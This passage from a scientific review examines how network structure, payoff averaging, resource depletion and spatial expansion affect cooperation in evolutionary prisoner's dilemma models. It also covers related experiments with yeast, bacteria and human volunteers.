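Santos and colleagues found that a negative S harms cooperators on these networks more than a high T does. The star shows why. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub loses 1 in each of its 20 games and gains 3 from each cooperating outer player, so with m cooperating outer players it earns 3m − 20. A defecting outer player earns 3. The hub therefore earns more only if at least eight outer players cooperate, whereas it needs only two in the weak game with the same T (1.5 when payoffs are scaled so that R = 1).

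Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a similar threshold for whole populations. They simulated a donation game on networks of 1,000 players with four links on average, and measured whether the number of cooperators tended to rise or fall at many shares of cooperators. The number always tended to fall on a regular network. On scale-free networks, at suitable payoffs, it tended to fall when the share of cooperators was below a critical value and to rise when the share was above it.

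They then had each cooperator contribute a single fixed amount, divided equally among its games. In the star, the hub would contribute 1 in total and earn 3m − 1, while a defecting outer player would receive only a twentieth of the hub's contribution, worth 0.15. One cooperating outer player is then enough for the hub to earn more than a defecting outer player. In the simulations on scale-free networks, the critical share fell to almost zero, and cooperation rose sharply. On regular networks, the change made no difference, because every cooperator there divides its contribution among the same number of games.

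### Averaged payoffs and costs per link

All these hubs are influential because they add up income from many games. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, gradually replaced total income with the average per link. The advantage of scale-free networks shrank steadily, and cooperation under full averaging was no higher than on regular networks.

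In the star with T = 1.5, a cooperating hub averages at most 1 per game. A defecting outer player averages 1.5, so it has no reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy it instead. Averaging therefore stops a cooperating hub from spreading its strategy, but outer players still copy a defecting hub, which still loses income each time one does. In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, strategies normally spread from players with many links to players with few, but with full averaging they spread the other way.

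A cost for each link has a similar effect. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda charged players for every game regardless of strategy. On a lattice everyone pays the same total, so the differences between players' payoffs don't change. On a network with hubs, even a fairly small charge removed the network's advantage for cooperation, because the best-connected players then earned less than others, and the strategies of players with few links spread instead.

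With a charge of 0.5 per game, a cooperating hub in the weak game needs 12 cooperating outer players, up from two, to earn more than a defecting outer player. With a charge of 1, it never does. The charge also leaves a defecting hub worse off than before. At 0.5 per game, it earns less than the cooperators beside it once only six of them are left, whereas without the charge it always earns more than they do. With the charge, the premise that more links bring a higher income no longer holds.

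This objection is serious because the usual choice of P = 0 can decide the outcome on a scale-free network. The effect is easy to miss because subtracting the same amount from T, R, P and S doesn't change the order of the payoffs or, on a lattice, the dynamics.

### Influence without extra links

A player can also be influential because others copy it readily, whatever it earns. Szolnoki and Szabó tested this in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, using lattices where every player has four neighbours. They randomly assigned each player to be permanently influential or ordinary. Neighbours copied influential players with the usual probability and ordinary players with a fraction of that probability, such as a tenth.

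On the Kagome lattice at T = 1.03 and K = 0.5, cooperation was highest when about half the players were influential. Defectors died out when the difference in influence between the two types of player was large enough. Unequal influence also raised the extinction threshold on the square lattice, but the effect vanished on both lattices as noise approached zero.

Making half the players slow to copy others, or weakening randomly chosen links equally in both directions, had almost no effect. This supports the argument about hubs, because a player's income changes when its neighbours adopt its strategy, and only influence makes them do so. A slow learner keeps its strategy for longer but attracts no more followers than other players. Szolnoki and Szabó, however, wrote that they could not find a simple explanation for their results.

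They also arranged the two types like the squares of a chessboard, so that no two influential players were neighbours. This raised cooperation at low T but lowered it at high T, which fits the claim that influential players need links to each other.

Szabó and Szolnoki later repeated the random arrangement with larger neighbourhoods. With 24 neighbours, T = 1.05 and K = 0.1, cooperators died out among equal players, as described earlier, and also when influential players had only about twice the influence of the others, whatever the mix of the two. With larger differences in influence, cooperators survived, and at the best mix they could take over. The best mix had fewer influential players when neighbourhoods were larger. When influential players make up 20% of the population, each has on average about five influential neighbours and 19 ordinary ones, much like a hub with followers and a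 few rivals.

Influence can also develop during the game. In *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2008) started with equally influential players on a square lattice and made a player more influential each time a neighbour copied it. According to *Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review of such models, players began with an influence of 0.01, and an increase of about 0.07 per success supported cooperation best. Increases near this value left a few players with much more influence than the rest.

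*Promoting cooperation in social dilemmas via simple coevolutionary rules* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2008) compared two rules that each let only one strategy gain influence. Under one rule, cooperators gained influence when a neighbour copied them, and under the other, defectors did. Rewarding defectors led to more cooperation in the long run. At T = 1.2 and K = 2, cooperators survived when only defectors could gain influence but died out when only cooperators could.

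Szolnoki and Perc explain that defectors are more successful in the random starting pattern, so rewarding them gives more players extra influence and divides the population more sharply. These players keep their influence if they later switch to cooperation. Each rule favoured the strategy it rewarded at first, but the order reversed once influential defectors had probably used up the cooperators around them.

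Unequal influence can also promote cooperation when payoffs are averaged per link. Szabó and Szolnoki cite earlier work in which influential players linked to one another had this effect on scale-free networks. Averaging takes away a hub's high income, but the hub can still attract followers if neighbours copy it readily for some other reason.

### The same hubs with different links

A scale-free distribution of links does not guarantee cooperation. In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) generated Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players with an average of four links each. They then repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of links, which changed who was linked to whom but not how many links each player had.

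Nath and colleagues ranked the networks on a scale with a maximum of 1, where high values mean hubs mostly link to other hubs. In the weak game with summed payoffs, cooperation was highest at around 0.4 and low near the top of the scale. At T = 1.31, most hubs in the networks near the top defected.

Some links between hubs may help cooperators while too many harm them, which would explain why the findings seem to conflict. In the two stars, the cooperating hub usually gains followers before it compares itself with its rival. If half its neighbours were hubs, half its comparisons would be with hubs, often while defecting hubs still had plenty of cooperators to exploit. Scientific American's *How Can We Promote Cooperation in an Uncooperative Society?* also lists "rich club" networks, whose hubs are closely linked to each other, among the structures where cooperation falters.

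Nath and colleagues suggest that hubs might not be responsible for cooperation. Their own counts are evidence against this, since the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs was highest on the networks where cooperation was highest. Their experiment shows that one cannot infer the level of cooperation from the distribution of links, but the contest between hubs could still explain why some of these networks have more cooperation than others.

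Cooperation also depends on the average number of links per player. In Pinheiro and colleagues' simulations with a cost per game, cooperators prevailed only on sparse networks. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, also found that unequal numbers of links were not enough to sustain cooperation when the average was high. An outer player in a star can compare itself only with the hub, but a player with many neighbours compares itself with any one hub much less often.

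### Clusters in a hidden geometry

Cooperators can also survive on scale-free networks by forming clusters, much as they do on a lattice. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied networks with many triangles, which can be mapped onto a disk. Hubs lie near the centre, and the angle between two players represents how similar they are. Players at similar angles tend to be linked, so most links from a sector stay inside it. A "metric cluster" is a group of cooperators concentrated in one sector.

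With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, these clusters formed from a random start. Cooperation first declined while the remaining cooperators became concentrated in a few sectors. Cooperation then spread outwards from these sectors until changes occurred only at the borders.

Kleineberg next set T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the same game as b = 3 and c = 1. Each network had 20,000 players with about six links on average, and half of them cooperated at the start. The outcome depended on where the cooperators were:

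| Initial cooperators | Final cooperation |
|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Very low |
| One connected group | Very low |
| Mostly on hubs | High if the network is unequal enough |
| One sector of the disk | About half if the network has enough triangles and is not too unequal |

The second and fourth rows differ because a connected group can still have many links to defectors, while cooperators in one sector have few and so form a compact cluster. They survived best when γ was above about 2.5 and the cluster had more than 1,000 members, far more than the nine in the smallest lasting block on a lattice. Their final share stayed close to the initial half, so the cluster hardly expanded. Because Kleineberg placed the cluster there, the result is evidence that such a cluster can survive at these payoffs, but not that one would form on its own.

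Hubs make these clusters harder to sustain because their links reach across the disk and expose cooperators to defectors in other sectors. Inequality in the number of links therefore helps cooperators who start on hubs but harms those who start in one sector. Kleineberg found both effects on real networks. On a map of internet connections (γ = 2.1), some payoffs sustained cooperation only when it started on hubs. On a network of scientific coauthors (γ = 3.9), some payoffs sustained cooperation only when it started in one sector. Links in the coauthor network are too evenly distributed for it to count as scale-free by Kleineberg's definition, but artificial networks with γ = 2.4 and γ = 2.9 showed the same contrast.

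Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, also found very different levels of cooperation on two real social networks. The difference was hard to explain from the networks' overall statistics, and they traced it to how the communities in each network were structured and linked to each other.

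## When defectors use up a real resource

A defector on a full lattice earns less when its neighbours copy it, but no resource runs out. If a neighbour goes back to cooperating, the defector immediately earns T from it again.

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) reviews the standard model of a fishery, in which the stock grows fastest at half the size its environment can support. Suppose the environment can support 100 tonnes of fish and the stock grows each year by 0.5 × stock × (1 − stock/100). If fishers take 20% of the stock each year, it settles at 60 tonnes and yields 12 tonnes a year. If they take 40%, it settles at 20 tonnes and yields only 8. If they take 50% or more, the stock eventually disappears.

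Models of cooperation represent these losses in two main ways. Some reduce payoffs wherever few players cooperate but keep the population the same size. Others let the population shrink, so a group of defectors can die out and leave empty space.

### Payoffs that depend on local cooperation

Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas*, used noisy pairwise copying with K = 0.1. On their four-neighbour lattice, each player belongs to a group of five, made up of itself and its neighbours. If n of the five cooperate, the player's payoffs from a cooperating neighbour are

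R = 1 + αn/5

T = T₀(1 + αn/5)

T₀ is the temptation without feedback, and α is the strength of the feedback. With α = 10 and the other two payoffs at zero, the incomes are:

| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 44 | 27 | 14 | 5 |
| Defector earns | 36T₀ | 21T₀ | 10T₀ | 3T₀ |

A lone defector earns 36T₀ and each cooperator beside it earns 27, so if T₀ is above 3/4, one of these cooperators soon copies the defector. Each defector in the new pair has three cooperating neighbours instead of four, and earns less from each because its group now contains one fewer cooperator. It therefore earns 21T₀, 42% less than a lone defector. Without feedback, the drop would be 25%. The cooperators beside the pair still earn 27, so if T₀ is below 9/7, one of the two defectors soon switches back.

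Lone defectors therefore wander, like the gangs in the basic game. When two meet, they weaken each other and only one survives.

The feedback also helps cooperators at the edge of a cluster. A defector in a recess that touches two cooperators earns 10T₀, while a cooperator on a flat edge earns 27. The recess therefore tends to close if T₀ is below 2.7, rather than below the 1.5 needed without feedback. In the simulations on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, cooperators survived at temptation values that eliminated them without feedback.

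Szolnoki and Chen also ran the model with feedback on one half of a 400 × 400 lattice and without it on the other, starting from large areas of defectors bordered by narrow strips of cooperators. With feedback, the cooperators advanced faster and along a smoother front, but they left lone defectors behind, so the half without feedback reached full cooperation first.

Szolnoki and Chen explain that lone defectors last so long because their cooperative surroundings raise the temptation. They also last because the feedback multiplies the payoffs but leaves K unchanged, which makes copying almost free of noise. In this run T₀ was 0.8, so without feedback a lone defector earns 3.2, its neighbours earn 3, and it copies one of them in 12% of comparisons. With feedback it earns 28.8, its neighbours earn 27, and the chance of copying falls to about one in 66 million.

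The model has the same weakness as self-play, because a cooperator counts towards its own group, which raises its own payoffs. At α = 10, a player with four cooperating neighbours gains by defecting only if T₀ is above 11/9, and a player with three gains only if T₀ is above 9/7. A pair of defectors shrinks if T₀ is below this same limit of 9/7.

Szolnoki and Chen calculate that feedback makes no difference in a well-mixed population, where defectors always win. But their calculation assumes that every player meets cooperators in proportion to their share of the population, which leaves out a player's effect on its own group. The incomes above imply that if players met in random groups of five, without a lattice, a population of cooperators would resist defectors up to T₀ = 11/9.

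### Populations that can shrink

In *Ecological public goods games*, Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) studied a well-mixed population that fills only some of the available places. Players meet in groups of up to eight for a public goods game with multiplier r, in which each cooperator contributes 1. Each place in a group is as likely to be empty as any place in the population. Players with higher payoffs reproduce faster, but everyone reproduces more slowly when less space is vacant.

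In the main example, the death rate is 1.2 and the birth rate of a player who earns nothing is at most 1. Defectors on their own therefore die out. With r = 3, the population changes as follows:

1. When the population is dense, most groups are nearly full. In a group of eight, a cooperator gets back only 3/8 of its contribution, so defectors earn more and spread.
2. As the share of cooperators falls, so do everyone's payoffs. Deaths outnumber births and places become vacant.
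3. Groups get smaller. In a group of two, a cooperator gets back 1.5 for every 1 it contributes.
4. Cooperators now earn more on average than defectors. Their share rises, the population recovers and groups fill up again.

These swings become smaller over time. According to the model's equations, the population settles with about 31% of places filled and about 40% of players cooperating. Without defectors, cooperators would fill about 60% of the places. But if they started in less than about 1.7% of the places, they would meet too rarely to replace their dead and would die out.

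The outcome depends on r and on whether defectors can survive alone:

| Outcome | Death rate 1.2 | Death rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies out | r below 2.366 | Never |
| Only defectors survive | Never | r below 2.546 |
| Both survive | r from 2.366 to 6.53 | r from 2.546 to 7.098 |
| Only cooperators survive | r above 6.53 | r above 7.098 |

At the higher death rate, the population can die out at any r if it starts with too few players or too many defectors. At the lower rate, defectors alone fill 20% of the places, so they become scarce but don't die out.

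Cooperators recover in this model without clusters to protect them, but only because groups become small. In those small groups, players no longer face a dilemma because each gets back more from its own contribution than it put in.

### Who takes the empty ground

*Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods* (Wakano, Nowak and Hauert, 2009) added space to this model by letting cooperators and defectors spread at random across a surface. With a death rate of 1.2, populations survived at some values of r below 2.366, where a well-mixed population always dies out. At r = 2.24, with defectors spreading ten times as fast as cooperators, the two formed lasting spots and stripes.

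The patterns form because defectors leave the places where they do well. Where cooperators happen to be common, both strategies multiply. Defectors then spread into the surrounding area faster than cooperators and reduce both populations there. Further out, there are few defectors, so cooperators can multiply again and start a new patch. If cooperators spread faster than defectors, space makes little difference.

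Wakano and colleagues write that cooperators in this model cannot protect themselves by clustering, because random movement keeps mixing them with defectors. Cooperators still gather in productive patches, but the patches have no sharp edge that keeps defectors out. When Wakano and colleagues held the population density constant, cooperation disappeared in both the spatial and non-spatial versions of the model. This is strong evidence that cooperators in the model depend on changes in density.

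Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found in *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* that cooperators can recolonise empty ground even when they always lose more by contributing than they get back from their own contributions. Each site of their eight-neighbour lattice holds one individual or none. An individual produces a public good, whose benefit is split equally between its own site and the eight around it. Its offspring can produce slightly more or less. Each unit costs the producer c and provides a total benefit of 10, of which the producer gets back 10/9, or about 1.1. With c = 4.5, the producer has a net loss of about 3.4 per unit.

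In a run at this cost that began with high producers, production soon fell so low that large patches died out. The survivors spread into the empty space and evolved into two lineages, cooperators that produced a lot and defectors that produced nothing and could not survive alone. The two lineages formed travelling waves. Cooperators reproduced into the empty space at the front, defectors invaded them from behind, and the defectors then died and left empty space for the next wave.

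Colizzi and Hogeweg let different producers compete at each end of a wave. High producers won at the front, because they filled the empty space faster, while low producers won at the back. Higher costs helped defectors advance and empty more ground, which gave high producers more room to spread. Average production was therefore lowest at costs between 2 and 3 and rose again above 3.

Defectors could always invade a cluster of cooperators in these waves, so the cooperators survived by spreading to empty ground. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the population, defectors took over and then everyone died out. The waves also needed a lattice much larger than the waves themselves, because some cooperators must reach empty ground before the defectors behind them catch up. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (2026), which combines a general model with a simulated biofilm, likewise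 reports that cooperators often cannot spread unless defectors are present.

### Clustering and total numbers

In *Spatial evolutionary dynamics produce a negative cooperation–population size relationship*, Tekwa, Gonzalez and Loreau (2019) argue that clustering can reduce the population, even if it helps cooperators and cooperators produce more, because crowded individuals compete with each other for resources.

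In their model, defectors have a growth rate of 0.1 and cooperators have 0.09. Each neighbour reduces an individual's growth by 0.1 through competition, and each cooperating neighbour adds back 0.05. Let C be how many times more often individuals meet their own kind than they would in a well-mixed population. A population of one strategy then settles at a density of

cooperators: 0.09/(0.05C) = 1.8/C

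defectors: 0.1/(0.1C) = 1/C

When cooperators and defectors are equally clustered, cooperators outnumber defectors by 80%. But if cooperators are more than 1.8 times as clustered as defectors, there are fewer of them than defectors.

Tekwa and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 36 × 36 patches, each of which could hold any number of individuals. They ran the model 40 times at each of eight movement rates, from 0.1 to 0.5 moves per time step. Across all 320 runs, populations with a larger share of cooperators tended to be smaller, but among runs with the same movement rate, they tended to be larger. Slow movement favoured cooperators but also limited the total population by keeping individuals crowded together.

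Cooperation itself therefore increased the population, and the overall pattern reversed only because movement affected both cooperation and population size. Tekwa and colleagues knew of no real case in which clustering had this effect. In the experiments they cite, populations were larger where there was more cooperation, but no experiment deliberately varied clustering.

Yeast provides another exception, in which defectors use a resource that others produce but do not always reduce the population. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) uses experiments and a mathematical model to explain why a population made up only of cooperators is not always the most productive. The work began with the finding that a mixture of cooperators and defectors gave the largest yield, according to *The Upside of Slackers*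 (Meadows, 2010).

Cooperators can also increase local numbers by removing something harmful. Jordan, Hutzenthaler and Metzler (2025), in *Selection for altruistic defense in structured populations*, simulated hosts that lose some fitness by slowing the growth of parasites in their own group. Random births and deaths made groups differ in size and in their share of defenders. If this loss was below a threshold, defence spread through the whole population, although defenders did worse than the other hosts in their own group.

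### Yeast colonies that spread

Many experiments use baker's yeast, which produces an enzyme called invertase to break down sucrose into simpler sugars. About 99% of these sugars diffuse away from the cell that made them, according to *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2013). Cells that produce invertase are therefore cooperators, and cells that use the sugar without producing the enzyme are defectors.

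In those experiments, the yeast went through repeated cycles of growth and dilution, and a population needed a minimum starting size to survive. In smaller populations, the cells were too sparse to produce enough sugar for each other. This minimum matches the density threshold in Hauert and colleagues' model. The experiments are evidence about a shared resource, but not about clusters, because each dilution mixes the cells.

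Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether cooperators could become more common in a growing colony. They engineered the defector strain to lack the invertase gene and to resist a drug that slows growth, so adding more of the drug to the food increased the growth disadvantage of being a cooperator. The food also contained enough other nutrients for defectors to grow slowly on their own, so they too could spread into new ground.

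In shaken liquid, cooperators grew faster than defectors when each strain was alone. When the strains were mixed and the drug put cooperators at a disadvantage, their share fell whatever it had been at the start. Van Dyken and colleagues then placed drops of the mixture on a solid surface. The share of cooperators fell at first, as in liquid, but rose as the colony spread outwards. Only a few cells founded each new stretch of the edge, so the colony separated by chance into sectors that each held one strain. Sectors of cooperators grew outwards faster and widened into the space beside them, leaving less room for defectors.

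A strain can also become common at the edge of a colony just because it happened to get there first. Van Dyken and colleagues calculate that even a harmful strain can spread this way. They therefore repeated the experiment on glucose, which yeast can use without invertase, and cooperators no longer increased. This is good evidence that the cooperators had succeeded because of the sugar they produced.

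In simulations, separation into sectors was not enough to favor cooperators. When a population could expand only along a line, cooperators took over the front no more often than they would have by chance. They did better on a surface, where fast sectors could overtake slow ones. Extra offspring there could move into empty space, which avoids the competition between relatives that cancelled the benefit of helping in Taylor's model. Cooperators keep this advantage only while the colony is expanding.

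The colony experiment mainly tests shielding, since cooperators gained once they were surrounded by other cooperators. It only partly tests depletion. Sectors of defectors grew slowly because they lacked the sugar that cooperators make, but the defectors did not starve or leave empty ground. Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, came closer to the travelling waves with linked yeast populations, in which cooperators at the front could "outrun" a wave of invading defectors.

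*Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations* (2024) describes another test of shielding, which examines cluster size more directly by using yeast that produces invertase in response to light. Cooperators benefited most from their own sugar when their patches were intermediate in size. Very small patches probably lose too much sugar to the cells around them.

Bacteria provide similar evidence. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary *E. coli* with a mutant that exploits it, in well-mixed flasks and in tiny artificial habitats. The two strains coexisted more stably in the habitats, which supports some form of shielding. In the flasks, the game changed over time and only eventually became a prisoner's dilemma, so a single measurement could have misidentified it.

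### Yeast strains that feed each other

Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013), in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, tested both shielding and depletion with three engineered strains of yeast:

| Strain | Needs | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Lysine | Adenine |
| Partner | Adenine | Lysine |
| Defector | Lysine | Nothing |

The defector grew about 2% faster than the cooperator when lysine was plentiful. Momeni and colleagues scattered equal numbers of the three strains on a gel, at 3,000 cells per square millimetre, and let them grow for six to eight generations. Defectors outgrew cooperators when the gel contained both nutrients, but the reverse happened when it contained neither.

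Without added nutrients, cooperators and partners grew into each other and formed tall mixed columns, with defectors in isolated patches around them. Momeni and colleagues showed how this happens by simulating a stripe of partners between cooperators and defectors. Both strains grow towards the partners, the source of lysine. Partners next to cooperators receive adenine and grow back towards them. Partners next to defectors receive too little adenine to grow, so the defectors there soon run short of lysine.

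This is a physical version of the argument that defectors lose the cooperators they depend on. Partners surrounded by defectors fail to multiply, though they never become defectors themselves. Cooperators gain because they end up with more partners nearby. The shielding differs from that on a lattice because cooperators benefit from being next to the partner strain rather than each other.

Momeni and colleagues first tested mixing by stirring six communities daily, but cooperators won in some and defectors in others, depending on which strain first acquired a useful mutation. So they repeated the test with strains that had already adapted to scarce lysine. This time, defectors gained when the cells were mixed, and cooperators gained when the cells were left in place.

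Cooperators also needed open space. When the starting cells already covered the surface, cooperators had no advantage in the centre of the community but gained at its expanding edge. In simulations, they lost their advantage if nutrients spread quickly to all cells, even when the cells stayed in place. Defectors also won on the gel if they carried a mutation that let them take up lysine at very low concentrations. In one simulation, the whole community died out when defectors initially outnumbered cooperators ten to one, even though the defectors had no growth advantage.

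*Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (2025) reports that cooperators' success depends on when the growing colonies first meet. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (2025) considers biofilms, in which microbes live in a sticky material they produce. The material slows the spread of shared nutrients, so the cells that produce the nutrients keep more of them. This can protect cooperators from defectors and stop the population from collapsing.

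## Experiments with people on networks

If people changed their strategies as the players in lattice models do, they would cooperate more when their neighbours stayed the same than when they changed every round, cooperators would form lasting clusters, and players would tend to copy neighbours who earned more. Researchers have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to play the game through linked computers. In each round, a participant chooses one move, plays it against every neighbour and then sees what the neighbours did and, in many experiments, what they earned. Unlike players in the models, people can remember earlier rounds and switch to a move that none of their neighbours made.

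### Three lattice experiments

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so every player had four neighbours. Players kept their positions in 15 groups and got new positions every round in the other 10. The payoffs were T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = 0, which is a donation game with b = 3c plus a fixed 10 cents per game.

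About 70% of players cooperated in the first round, whether or not they kept their neighbours. Cooperation then declined in both kinds of group, with no significant difference between them, and no stable clusters formed. Helbing and Yu (2010) suggested in *The Future of Social Experimenting* that 25 rounds were too few. In their simulations with self-play, payoffs fell at first and recovered only after about 40 rounds, so they recommended at least 60. But the students did not play against themselves, and two longer experiments showed no such recovery.

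In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 10/7 ≈ 1.43. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with new neighbours every round, then 58 with fixed neighbours again.

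Cooperation began above 50% in the first part and settled at a low level after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% throughout the shuffled part. When players had fixed neighbours again, it restarted at 32% but soon fell back. Grujić and colleagues also simulated the copy-the-best rule on a lattice of the same size. Depending on the starting pattern, either nobody or nearly everybody ended up cooperating, and no simulation settled at the level seen in the experiment.

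Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues used the same payoff values with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from across Aragón in Spain (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation on both networks fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. In 59 further rounds with shuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

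The comparison between the two networks is a weak test of whether hubs help cooperators. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link instead of their totals, so that they could not tell how many neighbours each player had. In the models, averaging payoffs like this removes the advantage of networks with hubs. Even pupils who copied the highest earner on their screen would therefore have had little reason to cooperate more on the network with hubs. The lattice result does not have this problem, because everyone there had four neighbours.

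### What people responded to

Grujić and colleagues sorted their 169 players by how they behaved in the last part of the experiment. Sixty-nine defected more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and nine cooperated that often. The other 91 reacted to their neighbours in a way that depended on their own last move.

Players who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody conditional cooperation". Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same dependence on a player's own last move on both of their networks. The largest payoff difference a player saw did not predict the player's next move.

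Grujić and colleagues' experiment gave little evidence that players copied their best-paid neighbour. More than 70% of moves were consistent with such copying, but about as many still matched after the researchers randomly reassigned the players' sequences of moves to different positions on the lattice. With only two moves to choose from, many moves will match by chance. No player claimed in the final questionnaire to have copied the best neighbour.

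Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues later reanalysed three lattice experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014). They found no significant evidence that players used copy-the-best or pairwise comparison, but they found evidence of moody conditional cooperation in all three experiments.

These findings contradict the clustering explanation's assumption that players compare earnings. If they don't, the income that cooperators gain in a cluster, and that defectors lose by spreading, has no effect on what players do next. Conditional cooperation can still keep a cluster together, because cooperators with many cooperating neighbours tend to keep cooperating. But it gives the cluster little chance to grow, since defectors at its edge are no more likely to start cooperating than those elsewhere.

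Grujić and colleagues looked for clusters in their data. The nine habitual cooperators in the last part of the experiment had an average of 1.33 neighbours who were also habitual cooperators, compared with 0.39 when the researchers placed players at random. The difference is large, but nine people are too few to establish that cooperators cluster. The first part had only three habitual cooperators, and no two were neighbours.

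*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) calculates that a population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Other models derive similar behaviour from different motives, so the experiments show how people behave more clearly than why. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, players learn from whether their own payoffs meet their aspirations, and the results again hardly depend on the network. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) combines self-interest with conformity to a norm.

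### Evidence that earnings matter

People do pay some attention to earnings. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, players were more likely to switch strategy when the best-paid neighbour using the other strategy out-earned them by more. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same data and found that players changed strategy in much the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

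Such evidence is ambiguous because the payoff difference depends on how many neighbours cooperate, so a player may be reacting to the payoffs or to the cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated the two by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players. They ran nine sessions of 50 rounds, each with 16 people on a 4 × 4 lattice. Players saw their neighbours' moves and earnings in five sessions and only the moves in the other four.

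Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both versions of the experiment. Players switched more often when the payoff difference was large, even if they could not see it, but the relationship was more than twice as steep in the statistical model when they could. This comparison is better evidence that people use earnings than a correlation alone would be, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that players may have been reacting emotionally to inequality instead of deliberately copying success. Their analysis also treated every decision as a separate data point, even though players in the same session influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

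Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in this experiment, so players who copied better-paid neighbours would mostly have copied defection.

### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had used payoffs at which theory predicts that cooperation will fail. They tested the condition b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. This condition comes from the death-birth model under weak selection. Their players were arranged in a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three players on either side.

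In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played for 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each had two neighbours, and the benefit to each neighbour was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined when players changed position every round.

For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and put them in groups of about 24. They tried all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours (k) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of two, four or six. In the second half of the game, cooperation stopped falling in the three combinations with b/c above k but kept falling in the other six. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was above k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Shuffling the players made cooperation decline even when b/c was above k.

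The online games lasted only 15 rounds, so the evidence for stability comes from the last seven. The laboratory experiment provides more convincing evidence for stability, but it tested only one combination of payoffs and neighbours.

Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, also found more cooperation on fixed networks. They recruited 225 people to play 50 rounds, again with two neighbours each. The median player cooperated in 38% of rounds with fixed neighbours but only 4% with shuffled ones. After the first ten rounds, cooperation on the fixed network rose slightly, clustering remained stable, and people who cooperated more often earned more.

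In a third version, players could pay to punish their neighbours. The median level of cooperation was almost the same, at 37%, but clustering was weaker. The median payoff per round fell from 1.52 to 0.58, about the same as with shuffled neighbours.

### Payoffs and network size

The condition b/c > k accounts for some of the disagreement. Traulsen and colleagues used a ratio of 3 with four neighbours, so the theory predicts that cooperation should fail. For games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues use an equivalent ratio:

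(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S)

With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, this is 17/3, or 5.67. That is too low for the eight-neighbour lattice of 2010 but high enough for the four-neighbour lattice of 2012.

The condition is exact only for large populations, and many of the experimental networks were small. If every player has k neighbours and all N positions are equivalent, the general result of Allen and colleagues becomes

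b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

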